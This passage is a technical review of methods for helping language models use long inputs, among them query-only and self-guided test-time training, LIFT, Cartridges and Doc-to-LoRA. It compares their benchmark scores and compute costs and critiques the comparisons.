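Bansal and colleagues designed query-only test-time training to counter score dilution, the loss of attention to a relevant passage as similar text accumulates. Updating all the weights would be too expensive, because new key and value weights would make the stored cache obsolete and force the model to reread the input at every step. By their count, one such step on 100,000 tokens costs as much as writing about 120,000 tokens. So they change only the query matrices:

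```
read the input once and store its keys and values
repeat 32 times:
    pick a random stretch of 128 consecutive tokens from the input
    predict each of its tokens, using the stored keys and values
    take one gradient step that changes only the query matrices
answer the question with the new query matrices and the same cache
```

The argument for this rests on a short calculation. Let $j^*$ be the relevant token and let the loss be minus the log of its attention share. With the keys fixed, the gradient with respect to the query is

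$$\nabla_{q_i}\big(-\log \alpha_{i,j^*}\big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}\,k_j - k_{j^*}\Big).$$

The sum is the average of all the keys, weighted by their current attention weights. A step against the gradient therefore moves the query towards the relevant key and away from that average. Suppose the query is $(1, 1)$, the relevant key is $(1, 0)$ and two irrelevant tokens share the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Without the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the relevant token gets 25% of the attention. One step with $\eta = 1$ moves the query to about $(1.15, 0.55)$ and raises that share to 31%.

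The loss in the proof can only be computed if the relevant token is already known. The algorithm doesn't have that information, so it trains on next-token loss over random stretches of the input. Its 32 stretches of 128 tokens cover at most 4,096 tokens, about 3% of a 128,000-token input, so they usually miss the evidence. The proof also moves a single query freely, while the algorithm changes a matrix that produces the queries for every token. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training on mostly unrelated stretches improves the search.

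In Bansal and colleagues' two controlled tests, updating the model on the input worked better than thinking, at least on longer inputs. With 10,000 tokens of code, Qwen3-4B located 20.2% of the planted bugs after the updates, compared with 10.0% with thinking, and the share of attention on the evidence rose from 0.12 to 0.35. In the longest transaction logs, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 8.4%. On inputs of 512 tokens, thinking was better in both tests.

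The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on LongBench v2, whose questions have four options, and on ZeroScrolls, a set of eight tasks on long documents.

| Test | Plain reading | Thinking | Query-only updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, average of six categories | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| – long dialogue histories | 20.5 | 30.8 | 43.6 |
| – structured data | 30.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| ZeroScrolls, average of eight tasks | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
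| – QuALITY, multiple choice on long passages | 40.5 | 76.2 | 87.0 |
| – MuSiQue, questions that need several facts | 17.1 | 7.5 | 30.5 |
| – GovReport, summaries of government reports | 24.9 | 20.2 | 33.5 |
| – QMSum, summaries of meetings | 10.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| – SummScreen, summaries of TV episodes | 9.9 | 8.3 | 9.9 |

The paper's headline gains, 12.6 points on LongBench v2 and 14.1 on ZeroScrolls, are measured against plain reading. That is a weak baseline on LongBench v2, where it scored 27.0%, barely better than guessing among four options. QuALITY alone accounts for 5.8 of the 14.1 points on ZeroScrolls, and thinking achieved most of that gain too. Compared with thinking, the updates gained 6.1 points on LongBench v2 and 8.6 on ZeroScrolls. The lead on LongBench v2 was about the same for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, at 6.5 and 6.3 points.

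Summarisation improved little, except on government reports with the smaller models. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difficulty in summarisation is writing well rather than finding text, so better queries can't fix it.

### What the updates cost

To compare the updates fairly with thinking, Bansal and colleagues matched the amount of computation. Each thinking token compares its query with about $T$ stored keys, where $T$ is the input length. An update on a stretch of $k$ tokens makes $kT$ comparisons, and computing the gradient roughly doubles that. Setting the two costs equal for $N$ updates gives

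$$T_{\text{think}} \cdot T \approx 2NkT \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{\text{think}} \approx 2Nk.$$

The rule allows $2 \times 32 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ thinking tokens for 32 updates on 128 tokens each, and the thinking model received that many.

Their timings don't fit this rule. For Qwen3-8B, the updates take as long as generating only 1,229 thinking tokens at an input length of 8,000, and 77 at 128,000. The reported update time is also about 20 seconds at every length, although under the formula it should grow with the input. If the timings are right, the thinking model had far more computation than the updates in the benchmark runs, so the comparison if anything favours thinking.

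On long inputs, the first full-attention reading takes almost all the time. On one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Qwen3-8B took 354 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and another 20 seconds to update. At 8,000 tokens, reading took 22 seconds, and the updates almost doubled the total time.

A majority vote over several answers was a stronger baseline than one long chain of thought with the same budget. With eight answers of about 1,000 thinking tokens each, Qwen3-4B scored 36.6 on LongBench v2 and 28.2 on ZeroScrolls, which reduces the advantage of the updates to about three and four points, respectively.

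Accuracy also depends on the learning rate. On 10,000 tokens of code, raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cut accuracy from 20.2% to 1.0%. The researchers picked the best rate for each dataset using held-out examples, which a user with one document and one question doesn't have. Results were fairly stable between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so a single default might work.

### Letting the model choose what to train on

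Random stretches of the input are an odd choice of training material when the model already has the question. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of training text matters on LongBench v2, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always reasons before answering.

| Training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4% |
| Random stretches of the input | 38.9% |
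| Relevant passages marked by GPT-5.5, which had the correct answer | 45.9% |

The marked passages were about as long as the random ones, so the 7-point difference comes from their content. That difference probably overstates what a perfect search could achieve, because GPT-5.5 knew the answer and may have favoured sentences that make the correct option look right.

Self-Guided Test-Time Training uses the model itself, instead of GPT-5.5, to choose the passages to train on. The model reads the text and the question and copies out up to eight passages that seem relevant. It then takes 16 gradient steps on them with the ordinary next-token loss and answers with the full text still in its context window. The weights are reset to their original values before the next question.

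The method trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each query matrix and keeps the original matrix fixed. A LoRA represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, $\Delta W = BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 holds about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The table compares accuracy or benchmark score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. LongBench-Pro is a newer benchmark with open-ended questions.

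| Model and test | No updates | Query-only updates | Self-guided updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongBench v2, under 64K | 46.7 | 44.7 | 47.7 |
| Same, 64K–128K | 30.7 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongBench-Pro, under 64K | 55.1 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Same, 64K–128K | 41.6 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench v2, under 64K | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.4 |
| Same, 64K–128K | 26.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-Pro, under 64K | 28.2 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
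| Same, 64K–128K | 19.4 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

Self-guided updates beat no updates in all eight rows, by 1.8 points on average, and beat query-only updates in seven, by 1.3 points on average. The largest gain over no updates, from 30.7 to 35.3, is the paper's headline 15% relative improvement. Several of the other gains are small enough to be noise.

In the middle column, query-only updates scored 0.5 points higher on average than no updates, but lower in four of the eight rows. One reason is that these baselines could reason at length, with up to 32,768 tokens of output for Qwen and 10,240 for Llama. Another is that Zhu and colleagues ran their own version of the method, with adapters and 16 steps instead of 32. The double-digit gains that Bansal and colleagues reported are therefore unlikely to carry over to a model that already reasons at length before answering.

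Training on the passages that were hardest to predict (those with the highest perplexity) worked less well than training on passages the model picked with the question in view, scoring 31.9% against 35.3% on the longer LongBench v2 inputs. A table of part numbers, for example, may be hard to predict but irrelevant to the question.

The method is also partly circular, because a model that can copy out the right passage has already done most of what a needle test requires. The paper doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of repeating the copied passages next to the question and skipping the training. On LongBench-Pro, Llama also failed to copy any valid passage for 39.9% of the questions and trained on random stretches instead.

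Self-guided updates also lose the frozen cache, the main source of the query-only method's efficiency. Each training step reprocesses the text before the chosen passage, which averages a little under 40% of the input, or roughly 50,000 tokens at a length of 128,000. At that length, the method still needed less computation than training on random stretches without a frozen cache, since those lie further into the text on average.

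### Why training on the text alone is not enough

The remaining methods train a small set of parameters on a document before anyone asks about it, then answer questions without the document in context. The obvious way is to train with next-token loss on the document's text until the model can recite it, but a model trained this way can often recite a fact without being able to use it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared training Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements with putting the same statements in its context window. Most of the facts were about invented things, so the model could not already know them. One set contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

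The gap was widest on a set of fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with the statements in context, but after training on them its accuracy was close to zero, far worse than guessing. This was because it favored names that had followed descriptions in the training text, whatever the question.

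This may be because a gradient step stores an association in only one direction. In the earlier single-matrix example, a step on "Ms Okafor" makes "Okafor" more likely after "Ms" but does not make "Ms" more likely after "Okafor". Likewise, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" teaches the model to continue from the name, but the question starts from the film. When the sentence is in the context window, the model can use attention to find it from either the name or the film and retrieve the other.

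Training sometimes generalizes more broadly. The trained model did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger invented hierarchy of animals and objects, with many related statements. Those statements may have given it other ways to reach the answer. Reading in context also had limits. For the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context window, partly because more text interfered with the model's answers.

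To address this, they had a model write out the text's implications before training. The model rephrased and reversed each sentence. It also read each document alongside all the others and wrote down what followed from combining them. Training on the original statements plus these inferences closed most of the gap, and in several tests the trained model did better than the model that read the documents in context. The trained model still did poorly on categories for which the training text stated only one fact.

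### Questions as training material

*LIFT* (long input fine-tuning; Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a single document. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes five or ten question-answer pairs about each sentence, using a short preceding paragraph for context. LIFT then trains a LoRA on the smaller model to answer these questions. The smaller model is never trained on the document's own text and doesn't see it when answering the user's questions.

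In one of their examples, a passage about the University of Notre Dame mentions that the Congregation of Holy Cross has its official headquarters in Rome. When asked where the headquarters are, a model trained on the raw passage put them in the university's Main Building, using phrases from the passage in the wrong places. The model trained on questions answered "Rome".

LIFT scored perfectly on Kamradt's needle test, where the needle is a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Training on the raw text gave unstable results that got worse as the text grew longer. LIFT's perfect score is weaker evidence of recall than it seems, because the instructions to the question writer for this test included a sample about the perfect way to start a Sunday in Portland, which is almost the same sentence as the needle. The writer then produced a question about the best activity in San Francisco,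 which was nearly the same as the test question.

Results on LooGLE, a benchmark of questions about long documents, are more informative. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Questions about one passage | Questions that combine passages |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text, cut to 8,000 tokens | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Training on the raw text | 33.9% | 25.2% |
| LIFT, 5 questions per sentence | 45.7% | 26.8% |
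| LIFT, 10 questions per sentence | 52.7% | 27.3% |

The reading baseline was limited to 8,000 tokens, the most Llama-3-8B accepts. LIFT's lead over it shows that covering the whole document helps, but not that LIFT beats a model that can read the whole document. Training on raw text alone is a fairer comparison, and adding questions to it helped a great deal with single passages but little with combining them. Doubling the number of questions had the same uneven effect. Mao and colleagues explain that questions about single sentences teach the model local facts but not how distant facts relate. Lampinen's group likewise found a need for inferences across documents.

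If a sentence averages 20 tokens and a question with its answer takes 40, writing ten pairs per sentence produces 20 times as much text as the document contains. With eight GPUs and the two steps running at the same time, LIFT could start answering within 10 seconds for an 8,000-token input. The model that writes the questions need not be large. When Llama-3-8B wrote its own questions, accuracy was 48.5% on questions about single passages and 26.9% on questions that require combining information.

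In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) freeze the model's weights and train a small key-value cache instead. They start from the keys and values of, for example, the document's first 2,000 tokens, and adjust them by gradient descent until the cache can be used in place of the whole document. The trained cache, or "cartridge", loads into the same slots as an ordinary one, so existing serving software can handle it.

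After training a cartridge on the raw text of a company's annual report, the model could recite the report perfectly from a cache 107 times smaller than the full one. But it did badly on other kinds of questions, such as those that needed reasoning. To fix this, Eyuboglu and colleagues have the model write its own training conversations, a method they call self-study. The model receives a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens and a generic instruction, such as to ask for a summary or to quiz a reader, and writes both the question and the answer.

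The cartridge then trains to reproduce the behaviour of a model that can see the chunk:

$$\min_Z \; \sum_{x,\,c} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c,\, x_{1:i}) \,\big\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the chunk, $x$ the conversation, and $Z$ the cartridge, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is called context distillation. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, while distillation also uses the probability that the model with the text in its context assigned to every alternative.

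Both parts mattered. In a test of translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a grammar book, distillation raised the score from 24.9 to 33.5 on the same conversations. Using five kinds of instructions instead of one raised it from 24.1 to 32.0. (The scale, chrF, measures overlap in short strings of characters.)

Averaged over the benchmarks, cartridges matched reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. The translation test uses a book of 484,000 tokens, but the model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepts only 128,000. A cartridge made from the whole book scored 11 points higher than reading the first 130,000 tokens, and about the same as reading a 60,000-token version cut down by hand to the relevant parts. None of these benchmarks requires recalling arbitrary strings, so they provide little evidence about passkeys.

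The researchers also compared cartridges with LoRAs of the same size. LoRAs scored lower on questions about the document and hurt performance more on other tasks. As the LoRA grew, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while accuracy with a cartridge of similar size fell by less than half a percentage point. Mao and colleagues found no such damage after training on questions for ten documents, so the harm may depend on the size of the adapter and the training recipe.

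### Networks that write the adapter

Cartridges and LIFT both run a new round of training for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a separate network once, so that it can produce a LoRA for any new document in a single pass. The network, with 309 million parameters, takes the frozen model's internal representations of the text and outputs the numbers for a LoRA on one matrix in each MLP layer. Its training objective is the same context distillation, applied across a very large number of documents. For a long text, it processes each chunk separately and adds up the results:

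$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B^{(k)} A^{(k)}$$

The adapter's capacity therefore grows with the document, unlike the fixed-size memories in the previous section.

Their needle test hid a four-digit number in filler, and Gemma-2-2B had to answer from the adapter alone. The network had trained on inputs of at most 256 tokens, yet recall stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length that Gemma accepts. This is far better than TTT-E2E's recall outside its window because the network had trained on the needle task itself, so it had already learned to keep only the four-digit number. This fits the argument about training rewards.

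It had no such advantage on real questions. The table shows results for questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each score is the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, divided by the overlap the same model achieved when given the text as input, truncated if it exceeded the context window.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
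| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.90 | 40 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.86 | 0.2 s |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.75 | 465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.70 | 73 s |

The first row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because its method trains on the question it will be asked. Doc-to-LoRA came close to that limit in a fraction of a second. On short passages, it reached about 82% of the score of a model that reads the passage. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a newer generator that computes the parts of the adapter together instead of one layer at a time. It beats earlier generators on document questions, but it too remains behind a model that reads the full text.

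Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, took the approach from small models to DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters. Most of their network doesn't depend on the target model, so they trained it first on five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and then adapted it to the large one, which took 64 NVIDIA H200 chips about three days. The test was to reproduce a document from its adapter, with the correct earlier tokens supplied at each step. These are the results for 32 long PDF documents:

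| Document length (tokens) | Next token right, with adapter | Next token right, no adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| 2,048 | 86.9% | 64.6% |
| 4,096 | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| 8,192 | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 16,384 | 25.4% | 67.6% |

The network had trained on at most 4,096 tokens in eight chunks. Beyond that length the adapter held almost no information, and at 16,384 tokens it made the model's predictions much worse. Doc-to-LoRA had also trained on at most eight chunks for its needle test, yet it worked on forty, probably because all but one of the terms in the sum can be close to zero in that test. To reproduce a whole document, every term has to encode its own chunk, and all the terms affect each answer.

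Even within the trained range, 82% token accuracy is low for exact recall. If errors were independent, a ten-token string would be fully correct about one time in seven. The training objective is also recitation, which LIFT and Cartridges found insufficient, and Devine and colleagues have not yet reported results on question answering. They plan to train on real tasks next and expect the adapter to be most useful alongside the text rather than in place of it.

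### One question or many

Preparing a document costs something once, and the saving comes with each question. If preparation takes $C$ seconds of computing and each question then takes $s$ seconds less, it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{s}$$

questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a good cartridge for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, or 14,400 chip-seconds. The 3-billion-parameter full-attention model in the TTT-E2E experiments needed about 9 seconds to read 128,000 tokens on one H100. If an 8-billion-parameter model takes three times as long, the cartridge costs as much as reading the text about 500 times.

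That estimate overstates the cartridge's advantage, because a service can keep the ordinary cache after the first question instead of rereading the input. But it must hold that cache in memory, which takes 84 GB for a 128,000-token input with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On one H100, Llama-3.1-8B's maximum output across all users, in tokens per second, falls 77-fold when their inputs grow from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Smaller caches let more users share a chip, and cartridges large enough to perform as well as reading the full input allowed about 26 times the throughput. Cartridges make sense for a tax code or a product manual that thousands of people ask about, especially if the training can run at night on idle machines.

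| Method | Needs the question first | Text in the window when answering | Work for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only updates | No | Yes | One reading, then 32 small steps |
| Self-guided updates | Yes | Yes | Selection, 16 costlier steps and a new reading, for every question |
| LIFT | No | No | Writing and training on 5 to 10 questions per sentence |
| Cartridges | No | No | About 30 minutes on eight chips |
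| Doc-to-LoRA | No | No | Under a second, once someone has trained the network |

For a single question about a contract, reading it is the sensible choice, and self-guided updates might add a point or two. Query-only updates could in principle serve several questions about the same text, since the random stretches don't depend on what the user asks. With a 128,000-token input and answers longer than about 1,000 tokens, LIFT takes less total time than reading, because the model no longer has to search the whole text for each new token.

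Methods that take minutes to prepare are unsuitable for a text that changes often, such as a codebase under active development. Doc-to-LoRA is fast enough, but on the questions above it scored 14% to 18% lower than a model that read the text, and that model had only 2 billion parameters.

A model updated on a document can still have the text in its context. On LooGLE's single-passage questions, LIFT's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.4% when the model also had the first 8,000 tokens of the document. On two of three long-document benchmarks, a model with both the Doc-to-LoRA adapter and the text did slightly better than one with the text alone. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the adapter helps when the answer lies in the part of the text that was cut off, or when irrelevant text distracts the model. They saw no such gain on short passages, where neither problem arises.
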